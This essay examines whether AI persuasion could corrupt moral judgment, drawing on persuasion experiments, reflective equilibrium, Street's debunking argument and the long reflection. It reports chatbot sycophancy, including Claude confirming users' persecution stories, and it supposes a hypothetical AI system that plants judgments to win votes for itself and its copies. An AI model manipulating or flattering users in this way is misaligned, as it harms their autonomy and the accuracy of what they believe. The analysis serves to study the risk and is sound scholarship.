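*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared one generic message on controversial American issues with messages that a language model tailored to the reader and with interactive exchanges that encouraged the reader to think the issue through. Neither alternative was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues agree that tailoring adds little, but they found that talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than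 reading a 200-word message it had written. Their result is less likely to be due to chance because their study had nearly 77,000 participants.

There is also little sign so far that AI systems' persuasiveness grows as fast as their other abilities. On the 2025 estimates, a model trained with ten times as much computation would gain about 1.6 points, though changes in the further training developers give a finished model made a bigger difference. The most persuasive standard version of GPT-4o in those experiments had an effect of 11.8 points, and the newer models in the 2026 contests had an effect of about 13. The issues and control groups were different, so these figures don't form a proper trend line. The contests also ended in May 2026 and cover no later model. Still, anyone who expects persuasion to grow without limit has to explain why the gains should accelerate. Hackenburg, Tappin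 and colleagues mention theories on which human psychology sets a limit.

A more basic difficulty is that the researchers paid people to take part. Both Hackenburg teams doubt that many people would spend a quarter of an hour unpaid discussing a policy with a stranger who wants to change their mind. The 2026 paper supports this doubt by citing *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), which compares chatbots with actual campaign advertisements. A message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. But reach is mainly a problem for a campaign that has to find an audience, and people in the charter example already talk to their systems every day about their own lives. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics.

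Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. In the experiments, each conversation had one persuader. In a real campaign the other side would have AI systems too, and a voter who heard both might end up roughly where she began, or better informed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe two ways this could fail. One side may have access to better systems, or both sides may get theirs from the same few companies, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. Equal access doesn't help in the second case.

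None of these experiments shows anything close to control of a person's values. Someone who rates a rent policy 60 instead of 47 after a conversation may have learned something about rents and still care about the same things as before. The earlier finding that chatbots can shift people's value priorities is more direct evidence about values, but those shifts were temporary. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but neither Hackenburg team tested a long series of them on one question.

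### Influence that nobody intended

In all of this work, someone told the system to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* instead examines the potential for ordinary conversations with an AI system to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. It covers about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which came from a single week in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

AI systems can shape beliefs through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. *Who's in Charge?* explains that training on human ratings can encourage this behavior. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories about people persecuting the user. In others, it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some of those users later regretted sending them and felt that the words had not been theirs.

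Such conversations were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives rates of 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, which would be about 1,150 and 250 of the conversations in the sample. These figures may overstate the harm, since they count conversations that *could* distort something, and many may have done no harm. But the researchers could only look at one conversation at a time, so they would have missed influence that builds up slowly without any single exchange looking alarming. Without a comparison group, nobody can say what the same users would have come to believe on their own.

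The user ratings are more worrying than the rates of potential distortion. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and that developers use to train other models. Although trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the answer with more potential for distortion higher. A company that trains its systems to please people could therefore make them distort users' beliefs more without intending to.

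### Wei Dai's two problems

In 2018, long before these experiments, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that people should expect much worse. He reasoned from a known weakness of machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. An attacker can also construct "adversarial examples", such as a photograph altered very slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. Dai saw no reason why human values would lack similar weaknesses.

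Dai's first problem is that well-intentioned AI systems might give people so much power so quickly, or create such strange situations, that people's moral development cannot keep up. In his example, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. She must decide whether she may shut the game down, and whether it matters if she saves it first, never intends to resume it, or knows that other copies are running elsewhere. Her moral instincts developed without any such cases, and Dai doubts that she should trust them here. An AI system that sincerely tries to discover what she most wants may make things worse, because searching for what she finds most appealing can also turn up inputs on which her judgment fails. The search might produce irresistible entertainment, or a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument that she had asked for herself.

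One commenter objected that a person's values cannot be wrong by their own standard, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to fail. Dai admitted he had no formal answer. His intuition was that values make sense only within a limited range of situations and give more or less random answers outside it, and that nobody should treat those random answers as what the person really values.

The second problem is deliberate manipulation. In a world with many AI systems, people would have a strong incentive to use theirs to change other people's values to their own advantage. Dai thinks attack is easier than defence here. An attacker can measure whether the target has accepted the new value or begun to act on it, and can use that result to train a machine. A defender has to train a machine to distinguish manipulation from useful information or discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the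 difference. The target could refuse all outside contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what an AI system told them, but she would then lose conversations that might improve her values. This also gives an advantage to people who feel sure of simple values, because they can tell their systems to block any message that might change their minds. Someone who thinks she still has something to learn can't do that without blocking messages she might learn from.

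An AI safety researcher replied that the comparison with image classifiers is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. Dai granted that people can use instinct and reasoning to check each other, and that this may be enough to stop other humans from exploiting most weaknesses. But he argued that both can be wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or that a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases where human persuaders had already overcome this safeguard, and he expected it to work less well against a stronger optimizer.

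Paul Christiano, whose essay on separating deliberation from competition came up earlier, accepted more of the argument. He agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. He described his disagreement with Dai as mild and quantitative, about how important and tractable this problem is compared with others. He also asked what the comparison with machine learning added. Dai answered that it had led him to think the failures are more common. He had once thought of them as rare software bugs, but now suspected that people judge sensibly in only a small region of possible situations.

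Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later built a simple version of the attack that Dai describes. Using more than 56,000 conversations, they trained a model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies for a chatbot to send. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points. As Dai expected, attacks are easier to improve when their success can be measured, but so far the improvement has been modest for models that were already persuasive.

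Protecting people from falsehoods looks less difficult than protecting them from manipulation in general. Listeners missed the false claims, but the automated fact-checker's ratings agreed well with those of professionals (a correlation of 0.84), so software could warn people about many of them. It could not detect whether a list of true claims was a fair selection, which is the kind of case that worried Dai. The experiments don't establish how widely people's good judgment extends, because they used familiar kinds of policy questions and ordinary conversation, where people probably judge best.

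### How much persuasion the argument needs

Premise 3 could still hold for a vote even if Dai is wrong about the worst cases. If the charter would lose by 45 to 55 without the AI systems' influence, the systems would need to convert only slightly more than one in eleven opponents for the charter to pass, provided that no supporters change sides. In the 2026 contests, 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with the various human persuaders. To turn an even split into 80 to 20, the systems would have to convert 60 per cent of opponents, which is more than a single conversation achieved even with paid participants and no rival persuader.

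The effect fades, but this is less reassuring when the decision is permanent, because opinions only need to stay changed until polling day to affect the result.

It also matters whether the influence is correlated. Thousands of human canvassers who disagree push voters in different directions, so much of their influence cancels out. A single system that talks with everybody can push them all the same way, so even a small effect per person can decide the result. The discussion of democratic ratification includes the arithmetic. Companies that train their models on similar ratings might produce some of the same correlation without coordinating.

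Persuaders face a higher bar in reflective equilibrium and the long reflection than in an election, because there is no polling day on which a temporary change of mind would be enough. They would have to change convictions in a way that survives later argument and reconsideration, and an effect that drops from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months is unlikely to do that. For these two procedures, premise 3 depends much more on Dai's argument, or on what years of conversation might do, than on anything researchers have measured.

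## Reflective equilibrium with steered judgments

In reflective equilibrium, a person can test a moral judgment only against her other beliefs, so how far the method can correct steered judgments depends on what else she believes.

### From judgments to principles and back

The method began as a way of using other people's verdicts. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) started with judges of normal intelligence who know the facts, listen to reasons, are aware of their own prejudices and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He didn't require them to hold any particular principle, since he wanted their agreement to support principles. He then selected some of their judgments and looked for principles that would yield the same verdicts, case by case, if someone applied them deliberately.

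Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), turned this into something one person can do alone. Norman Daniels developed it further in a 1979 paper (reprinted in *Justice and Justification*, 1996). In their version, a person selects her considered judgments and proposes principles to fit them. She also brings in background theories, such as a theory of what makes someone the same person over time, and asks which principles they support. She then gives up principles that clash with her firmest judgments, and judgments that clash with well-supported principles, until everything fits.

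According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels required the background theories to support the principles on grounds partly independent of the judgments those principles already fit. Otherwise, a person seeking equilibrium would be counting the same conviction twice.

### A calm, confident, engineered judgment

Rawls wants judgments in which our moral capacities are "most likely to be displayed without distortion", so he excludes hesitant judgments and those affected by fear, distress or a stake in the answer. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* has a longer list of tests, including one that requires a careful inquiry into the facts, which rules out haste. Rawls justifies two others by calling fear and partiality "recognized obstructions" to finding out what is just.

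These exclusions depend on how a judgment came about. If a frightened juror and a calm one reached the same verdict, Rawls would use only the calm juror's. The method therefore already includes Premise 2 of the argument, that authority depends on how people came by their beliefs.

Rawls does write in the 1951 paper that the actual causes of considered judgments are "irrelevant" to his method, whether the judgments come from an intuition of moral qualities or from emotions with psychological and social causes. But he is discussing judgments that have already passed his tests, so the passage does not make the tests pointless. If an engineered judgment passed them, however, he would have no further question to ask about its origin.

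An engineered judgment could easily pass most of Rawls's tests for considered judgments. Suppose Ines spends an unhurried evening talking with an AI system about digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences. She is neither upset nor frightened, she wants the right answer, and she learns many true facts. By the end she feels sure. The system stands to gain from her conclusion, but Rawls's test asks only whether the person judging does, and Ines doesn't. His preference for confident judgments makes the problem worse, because a good persuader leaves people confident. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a defence of the wide version, would drop the confidence requirement and let people weigh their hesitant judgments along with the rest. They would then at least consider a conviction that is shaky but sound.

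Two of the 1951 tests might exclude judgments that the system has steered. The first requires that competent people at other times and places have reached the same judgment on similar cases. If the system had persuaded only Ines, her judgment would fail this test because everybody else disagreed with her. But a system that talks with everybody could produce the agreement too. Earlier generations would still be a check on many questions, though hardly on digital minds, which they never had to judge. The second test excludes hypothetical cases and prefers familiar ones. It fits Wei Dai's suspicion that people judge sensibly only within a limited range of situations, but it would leave Ines with almost nothing to say about digital minds. Rawls did not repeat this test when he described considered judgments in 1971.

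Rawls's reason for excluding some judgments also applies to cases he did not list. He wants circumstances in which "the more common excuses and explanations for making a mistake" are absent. In 1971, a machine having engineered someone's judgment was not a common explanation. If it becomes one, anyone who follows his reasoning should exclude those judgments too. This exclusion would be harder to apply than the one for fear, which people usually notice, because they often cannot tell when someone has steered them.

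### Five judgments about digital minds

Ines now holds five considered judgments. She formed three of them by herself, and for the sake of the example all three are sound. The system planted the other two, because it wants votes for itself and its copies. Ines compares two principles:

- Equal Standing: every mind that can suffer and reason has the same rights as every other, including a vote.
- Protection Only: every mind that can suffer is safe from harm, but only minds that cannot copy themselves may vote.

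| Judgment | Origin | Equal Standing | Protection Only |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to torment a digital mind for fun. | Ines | fits | fits |
| It is wrong to delete a digital mind that wants to go on, just to save electricity. | Ines | fits | fits |
| Nobody should gain voting power by making copies of himself. | Ines | clashes | fits |
| A digital mind that can follow a political argument should have a vote of its own. | system | fits | clashes |
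| An election is unfair if most of the minds it affects have no say in it. | system | fits | clashes |

If Ines had only her own three judgments, Protection Only would fit all three and Equal Standing would fit two. With one planted judgment added, each principle would fit three. With both planted judgments, Equal Standing fits four and Protection Only fits three. Ines reasonably adopts Equal Standing and gives up her sound judgment about copying. She may dismiss it as an old prejudice in favour of humans.

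Many readers will find the planted judgments attractive, as a competent persuader would want. Neither mentions copying, and each sounds like ordinary democratic decency. The system never had to argue against the judgment about copying, because Ines did that herself by following the method correctly.

No serious defender of the method would simply count judgments. If Ines felt much more strongly about copying than about the rest, she could keep that judgment and reject the planted pair. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* allows one weighty commitment to outweigh many small ones, or the reverse. But a persuader can influence how strongly someone holds a judgment, as well as how many judgments they hold.

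The timing of the persuasion may matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts versions of reflective equilibrium that give a person's initial judgments some priority with Michael DePaul's "radical" version, which allows a complete conversion to the outlook of a Marx or a Nietzsche. Giving initial judgments priority would help a system that persuaded Ines before she began to reflect, while removing that priority would make it easier for a system to persuade her later. Rawls acknowledged that both the starting judgments and the course of reflection might affect which equilibrium a person reaches, and thought it useless to speculate about how.

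### Coherence and credibility

Philosophers raised a version of this worry long before anyone discussed persuasive AI. In 1979, Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the beliefs a person initially holds more firmly are more credible. He argued that if the initial beliefs have no credibility, making them coherent cannot give them any, and the result may be a coherent fiction. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the example of someone who calmly and confidently judges that people ought to kill at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard account would have to accept this as a considered judgment.

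Planted judgments make the objection more specific. Agreement between two witnesses who have never met is a reason to believe their story, but it is hardly any reason if the same lawyer coached them both. Ines treats the two judgments about voting as independent support for Equal Standing, although they have a single source.

Defenders of the wide version reply that credibility comes largely from the process. A person who has examined many principles, arguments and theories, and changed her mind where necessary, usually has a more credible view than someone who has not. Daniels, in an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the method does not need a class of beliefs with guaranteed credibility, because even the "fixed points" remain open to revision. Baumberger and Brun concede more to the critics by requiring that enough of the commitments a person ends up with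 have some credibility that does not come from how well they fit together.

The reply has force in Ines's case. If she looked at more principles, she might think of one on which every reasoning mind has full rights but all copies of one mind share a single vote. Like Equal Standing, it fits four of her five judgments, but it keeps the one about copying. She could also look for parallel cases in which the system has nothing to gain, such as whether a businessman who splits his company into a thousand companies should get a thousand votes. The philosopher Edward suggests something similar in answer to another objection from Kelly and McGrath, that Rawls would exclude sound judgments by excluding interested ones. A person of colour has a stake in the wrongness of racial discrimination, but he could start from the judgment that a university should not fire someone over a tattoo and reach much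 the same principles.

She can also use what she knows about persuasion as a background theory. Rawls expects people to revise a judgment more readily when they find an explanation that undermines their confidence in it, and "a system that wanted votes talked me into this" is such an explanation. She doesn't need to be sure of it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that if nobody steered her she would come to hold each judgment about voting with probability 0.6 if Equal Standing is correct and 0.2 if Protection Only is. Holding both would then favour Equal Standing by 0.36 to 0.04, or 9 to 1. Suppose also that her judgment about copying favours Protection Only by 5 to 1, that the two judgments about cruelty and deletion favour neither, and that she began with even odds. If *s* is the chance, before she considers that she holds the pair, that the system set out to plant it and would have succeeded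 whichever principle was correct, the pair favours Equal Standing by this ratio:

(*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.36) / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.04)

| Chance that the system planted the pair | Ratio in favour of Equal Standing from the pair | Ines's final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.8 to 1 for Equal Standing |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 to 1 for Protection Only |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 to 1 for Protection Only |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5 to 1 for Protection Only |

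A one-in-ten suspicion that she was steered is enough to reverse her conclusion, because she would be much more likely to hold both judgments if she had been steered than if Protection Only were true and she had not been. The calculation helps her only because she suspects the right two judgments. A company that profits from running digital minds might have planted the judgment about copying instead, and if she suspected all her judgments equally, she would have little left to reason with. If nobody had steered her, the same suspicion would make her undervalue good evidence.

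Daniels's independence condition helps less than it appears to. Suppose the system teaches Ines a theory of personal identity and, separately, a view about voting. The theory rests on its own set of judgments, perhaps about memory and teleportation, so she satisfies the condition when she uses it to support Equal Standing. But although the theory and the view are logically independent, both came from the system. To repair her judgments, she needs beliefs from another source.

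### When the tools of reflection are steered too

If the system has shaped Ines for years, she may not have such beliefs. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes the best-known argument of this kind, though about evolution. It argues against moral realism, the view that some things are right or good whatever anybody thinks about them. Natural selection has deeply influenced what people value, and Street asks realists how that influence relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, most of our value judgments are probably wrong, just as a boat drifting with wind and tide will probably not reach Bermuda. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but Street rejects this as bad science.

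A realist may answer that people have had thousands of years to reflect on their inherited values and correct them. Street replies that people can assess one value judgment only by relying on others, so if the same influence distorted those too, more reflection doesn't remove the distortion. Moshammer's master's thesis extends Street's argument from evolution to social and cultural influence, and the influence of AI systems would be another case.

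Some evidence suggests that reflection can fail to correct for even minor influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of moral questions influenced professional philosophers' answers. Neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. An influence on Ines's sense of which arguments are fair, or whom to trust to correct her, would presumably be harder to notice than the order of two questions.

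Steering by AI systems differs from evolution in ways that matter to Street's dilemma. Natural selection acted on everyone's ancestors, so nobody can consult a person it didn't affect, but people can still read books written before the AI systems existed. The systems could also be much more selective, changing only the judgments that affect their own interests. Street rejects the reply that evolution led people to track moral truth, but the same reply might be true of an AI system. A system that was good at moral reasoning and steered people towards the truth would give them judgments that track it, just as the benevolent adviser's town built only good flood walls. People would need some reason to believe they had such a system, and judgments it had already shaped would be poor evidence for that.

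Street's argument also faces a general objection. *moral lottery* (2011), a blog post replying to her, quotes with approval the point that nobody could show that natural selection gave us true normative beliefs without assuming that some normative beliefs are true. The post does not count this against those beliefs. With or without AI, nobody can check all their values without relying on some of them, so the lack of such a check cannot be what makes a belief corrupt.

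The philosopher Katia Vavova offers a more exact test for irrelevant influences, which are causes of a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. Learning of such an influence matters only if it gives a person good reason, independent of the belief in question, to think she is mistaken. Suppose a woman learns that she opposes the death penalty because she grew up in Norway. She would probably think otherwise if she had grown up elsewhere, but that alone does not show that Norwegians are wrong. If she learns instead that a hypnotist drew her opinion from a hat containing twenty incompatible ones, she has reason to expect a mistake, since at most one of the twenty can be right, and that reason doesn't depend on any view about the death penalty.

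When the system has planted only two judgments, Ines can meet this test. She may discover what the system stood to gain and that it persuaded other people of the opposite when that suited it, and she can consult her other values. But if the system has shaped everything she might appeal to, she has no independent moral grounds for concluding that it misled her, and on Vavova's test she may have no reason to change her mind. That result is reassuring about ordinary upbringing but alarming about a thorough persuader, which would be safer from her doubts the more of her outlook it had changed. Even if she trusted none of her moral judgments, a factual record could still give her a reason for doubt, such as a log showing that the system would have argued the other way for a different owner.

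### Losing track of the truth, or changing it

The calculations about Ines assumed that one of the principles was correct whatever she thought. A realist can accept that assumption and define corruption as the failure of her judgments to respond any longer to the moral truth, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. The thermometer may be right on a mild day, and the system may have planted a true judgment, but neither the reading nor the judgment is much evidence. For a realist, reflective equilibrium therefore has an evidential role, and the sensitivity standard applies.

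Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what people would conclude by following a suitable procedure. On a simple version, Ines has a reason to do something if she would judge that she has one in reflective equilibrium. If the planted judgments survive her reflection, then on this view she has not lost track of the moral truth. Equal Standing is now correct for her, and the system has changed what she has reason to do as well as what she believes. Street argues that antirealists can avoid her dilemma. They deny that there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, so they need not worry that evolution has led us away from such truths. The same reasoning would imply that the system's influence is harmless, unless the constructivist specifies a procedure that excludes it.

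Rawls's original position may seem to offer a way out. On a contract doctrine, Rawls writes, the principles that people would choose in the original position determine the moral facts, and no AI system can talk to imaginary people. But real people decide how to describe the original position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they should use such a device only if it fits their own judgments in wide reflective equilibrium. A population with steered judgments might prefer an original position in which every copy of a digital mind has a seat. (The idealized advisers that come up in the discussion of actual and idealized consent raise a similar problem.)

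So a constructivist has to define corruption as a fault in the procedure. She could exclude judgments that people formed without being able to weigh the reasons, or judgments they would not have held without the system. She could also let Ines decide, on reflection, which influences to accept, but that would fail if the system had made Ines grateful for its help, as the converted Bob was glad to have his conspiracy theories. Whichever definition the constructivist adopts, she treats protecting minds as part of what makes an answer right, whereas a realist protects them so that people can find the right answer.

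Rawls relies on a condition of this kind when he assumes that people develop their sense of justice "under normal social circumstances". He could leave "normal" undefined in 1971. If children learned to argue by talking with AI systems every day, those conversations would be normal in the sense of usual. A constructivist who wanted to exclude them would need a moral account of normal circumstances, and would have to defend it with considered judgments that were themselves formed in particular social circumstances.

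## The long reflection when its participants can be influenced

Ines could test each judgment only against her own beliefs. In the long reflection, billions of other people could also look for mistakes, and they would have centuries or more to find them. But the extra time would also let the effects of a small, steady influence accumulate.

### Security first, then reflection

MacAskill began describing the long reflection in interviews in 2018, two years before Ord published his three-part plan. He was motivated by the terrible moral mistakes that past generations made confidently. Aristotle was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making mistakes just as bad. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years. For a civilization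 that might last billions of years, he said, this would be like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (Future of Life Institute, 2018), MacAskill hoped that if a correct moral view exists, well-informed people would converge on it given the time a long reflection allows. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter. Ord's test is whether people in a thousand years would still agree with the conclusion. Both treat agreement as evidence, so both have the same problem as the charter vote. If a persuader kept talking to everyone for a thousand years, people might still agree at the end, whatever it had persuaded them of.

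Ord puts security before reflection, and *What is existential security* explains why the risk of catastrophe has to stay low permanently. Even a very small yearly risk makes a catastrophe almost certain if it continues for long enough. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 each year, for example, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

According to the EA Forum entry on the long reflection, critics doubt that humanity could become safe enough to begin it without first making irreversible decisions about global government, space and enhancing human minds, which are the decisions it was supposed to reflect on. Protecting minds raises the same difficulty, because whoever filters out corrupting influences must already have a view about which influences are corrupting.

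Wei Dai disagrees with Ord's order for a different reason. Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) argues that people have too many flaws to be safe, however long they think. For example, they can easily be manipulated by flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding philosophy, and they don't realize how bad they are at philosophy. Dai therefore thinks humanity can become secure only after it has largely corrected itself. Before then, people might get stuck with the wrong values or end the process early out of overconfidence.

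Ord replied in the comments that he agrees with much of this and sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He would still deal with current dangers before starting the reflection, although he admits that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also said he had always imagined the reflection happening *before* anyone built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at everything.

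### Viatopia

In January 2026, Forethought published MacAskill's essay on viatopia, a more recent proposal for a world that already has superintelligence. Viatopia is his word for a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to reach a future nearly as good as possible, even if nobody knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one version, and there could be others. MacAskill compares such a society to a teenager who gets a good education before she knows what she wants to do in life. He rejects designing a perfect society now because past utopias look horrible to later generations. He also thinks that fixing urgent problems one at a time would give people no way to choose between them when many huge problems arrive at once.

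His provisional list of conditions includes several that a population with steered minds could meet.

| Condition for viatopia | Could people with steered minds meet it? |
|---|---|
| Abundance, science, peace and very low catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Many futures remain possible | Yes, but people may never want some of them |
| People can reflect on their values and want to | They may reflect a great deal, using steered judgments |
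| Better arguments win out over time | No, if the steering decides which arguments win |
| Decisions help people realize what they value | Yes, including values that a persuader gave them |
| Nobody can easily overturn these structures | Yes, and the steering may become permanent too |

The condition about better arguments applies the sensitivity standard to a whole society, because it requires that an argument's success depend on its quality. It therefore presupposes protected minds, at least to some degree. The conditions about decisions and stability do not, but meeting them without protected minds could do harm. If a persuader has shaped what people want, an excellent system for giving people what they want, which nobody can easily overturn, would efficiently carry out the persuader's wishes.

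MacAskill had already written in 2022 that society should discourage lying, "bullshitting" and brainwashing during the reflection, especially by people in power. That rule would cover many false claims, but not a selective list of true facts like the flood-wall builder's.

### How a small push adds up

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever directions they take, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. They picture reflection as an at least partly random walk, and conclude that today's moral agreement is weak evidence that people will agree after reflecting for much longer.

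A simple model shows what happens to such a walk if somebody also pushes the walkers. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers. Imagine a person's view as a position on a line, such as how much she values permanence compared with the freedom to change things later. Each book or conversation moves her a step of typical size *s*, in either direction with equal probability. An AI system adds a push *b*, always in the same direction. After *n* steps:

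typical distance from wandering = *s* × √*n*

distance from the push = *n* × *b*

The wandering grows slowly because steps in opposite directions partly cancel, while the pushes add up. The two distances are equal when *n* = (*s*/*b*)², which is 10,000 steps if the push is one hundredth of a step.

| Steps | Wandering, in units of *s* | Push, in units of *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
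| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

At one step a year, the push would take 10,000 years, the length of MacAskill's original suggestion, to have as large an effect as the wandering, but at one step a day it would take 27 years.

The push is also hard to notice. Someone could estimate it from the person's average movement per step, but after *n* steps random wandering would make that estimate wrong by about *s*/√*n*. The push stands out only once it is larger than this error, which again takes about (*s*/*b*)² steps. By the time anyone could detect it from her history, it would have moved her about as far as everything else combined. This is a problem for Ord's hope that people will notice slow traps. Researchers could find the push sooner by comparing many people, provided some had escaped it.

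If the system pushes everybody's views equally, they will still differ as much as before, so the amount of disagreement wouldn't reveal the influence either. People could disagree as widely as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect while the average view moved steadily in one direction.

One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested using the values of 2026 as an alarm. If almost everyone later holds values that people in 2026 would hate, an all-consuming ideology has probably taken over. But moral progress could set off the alarm as well as manipulation. The commenter admitted that earlier civilizations with the same rule would probably have kept the belief that wives should obey their husbands.

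### When arguments pull people back

The model so far assumes that nothing corrects the walkers. If better arguments do win out over time, they should pull people back towards the correct view, supposing there is one. Say that at every step, good arguments remove a fraction *k* of the remaining distance. The push then stops adding up once the pull cancels it, at a distance of *b*/*k*. The wandering also stops growing. With a push of one hundredth of a step, the long-run distances are:

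| Fraction corrected at each step | Distance from the push, in units of *s* | Wandering, in units of *s* |
|---|---|---|
| None | grows without limit | grows without limit, but more slowly |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 71 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 7 |

How much protection minds need depends on how strongly good arguments attract people. If arguments correct one hundredth of the error at each step, the push hardly matters, however long the reflection lasts, but if they correct only one ten-thousandth, the push eventually matters more than all the wandering.

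*Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to think the correct view may attract people only weakly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people with very different starting points would converge only if something drew them to the correct view, such as much stronger arguments for it. Nothing could do this if there is no correct view, and even if there is one, people may find it so strange that they refuse to act on it or prefer not to learn it.

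Instead of pushing people toward a particular view, a persuader could also make them correct fewer of their mistakes over time. An AI system could do this by making people slightly less curious or more suspicious of critics, which would leave them with no new opinion that anyone could trace to it. Street's point about evolution applies here too, since reflection cannot easily remove an influence that has also affected how people reflect.

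In experiments on AI persuasion, most of the change in people's opinions wore off within months. But this moved them back toward their earlier views, whether or not those were right, and a system that talks to them every day could renew the change.

### Where an adviser could push

Advanced AI could also strengthen the correction. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could have AI systems run billions of separate reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought. The systems would probably correct many factual errors and plain mistakes in reasoning, which may cause much moral disagreement.

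MacAskill and Moorhouse still don't expect agreement, because reflection involves choices that facts and logic leave open. A person has to decide how much weight to give her first intuitions against a simple and powerful theory, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from her present values she is willing to go. They call such choices "free parameters" and use them to explain why honest people might reach very different conclusions. But an adviser could also push her one way on each of these choices without saying anything false or making a mistake.

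Even a reading list can influence a participant. The commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* who proposed the 2026 alarm also points out that someone who wants to learn a lot of facts before settling her ethics must learn them in some order. Whatever she reads first, whether world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, will affect how she understands the rest. If she asks an AI system where to start, it has to choose an order for her, and there may be no neutral order.

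People might avoid being pushed by choosing advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this as a reason superintelligent advice may not lead people to the same view, since many may want advice on how to pursue their present values but not on whether those values are mistaken.

They also list ways a reflection could fail before it gets going. Like "epistemic black holes", some ideas might be so catchy that most people who consider them adopt them, and might then discourage any further change. In the model, such an idea is a single enormous step after which the person stops walking. AI systems that generate and test many versions of an idea to attract attention could produce one by accident, without anyone intending to manipulate people.

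### Communities behind a shield

The simplest way to avoid someone's influence is not to talk to them. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described how AI could make such isolation much easier and give people better reasons to want it. He assumed for the sake of argument that no AI takes over, that power remains widely spread and that everybody has enough to live on. Even so, he expected the outside world to become frightening. AI labour would be so cheap that it would be worth working out how to manipulate each individual, something that now happens mainly to the very rich. A person who flirted with you might be following a plan that an AI system had spent the equivalent of years preparing.

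Parents who want to shield their children from the surrounding culture now have to check books and websites themselves, and their children may later struggle to find work. In Shlegeris's scenario, AI systems write thousands of gripping novels that fit the community's values, teach excellent mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. Nobody needs a job, so isolation does little economic harm. If medicine also ends ageing, the elders who set the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025.

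Shlegeris doubts that such communities will open up once their members have thought things through, as some people expect. He thinks most people who had to choose between a belief at the core of their identity and the rule "believe what you would believe if you were smarter and better informed" would keep the belief. He expects that a devout Christian whose AI system told him his faith was unfounded would look for a different one. Shlegeris offers no survey to support this, and he says he isn't confident about the scenario as a whole. He thinks people who hold the opposite view value truth-seeking above most things and assume that everybody else does too.

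MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suspect that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on what is ultimately good, would expect their views to survive it, or would regard their own more reflective self as alien and undesirable. They add that explaining that self's conclusions might not help, and compare it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

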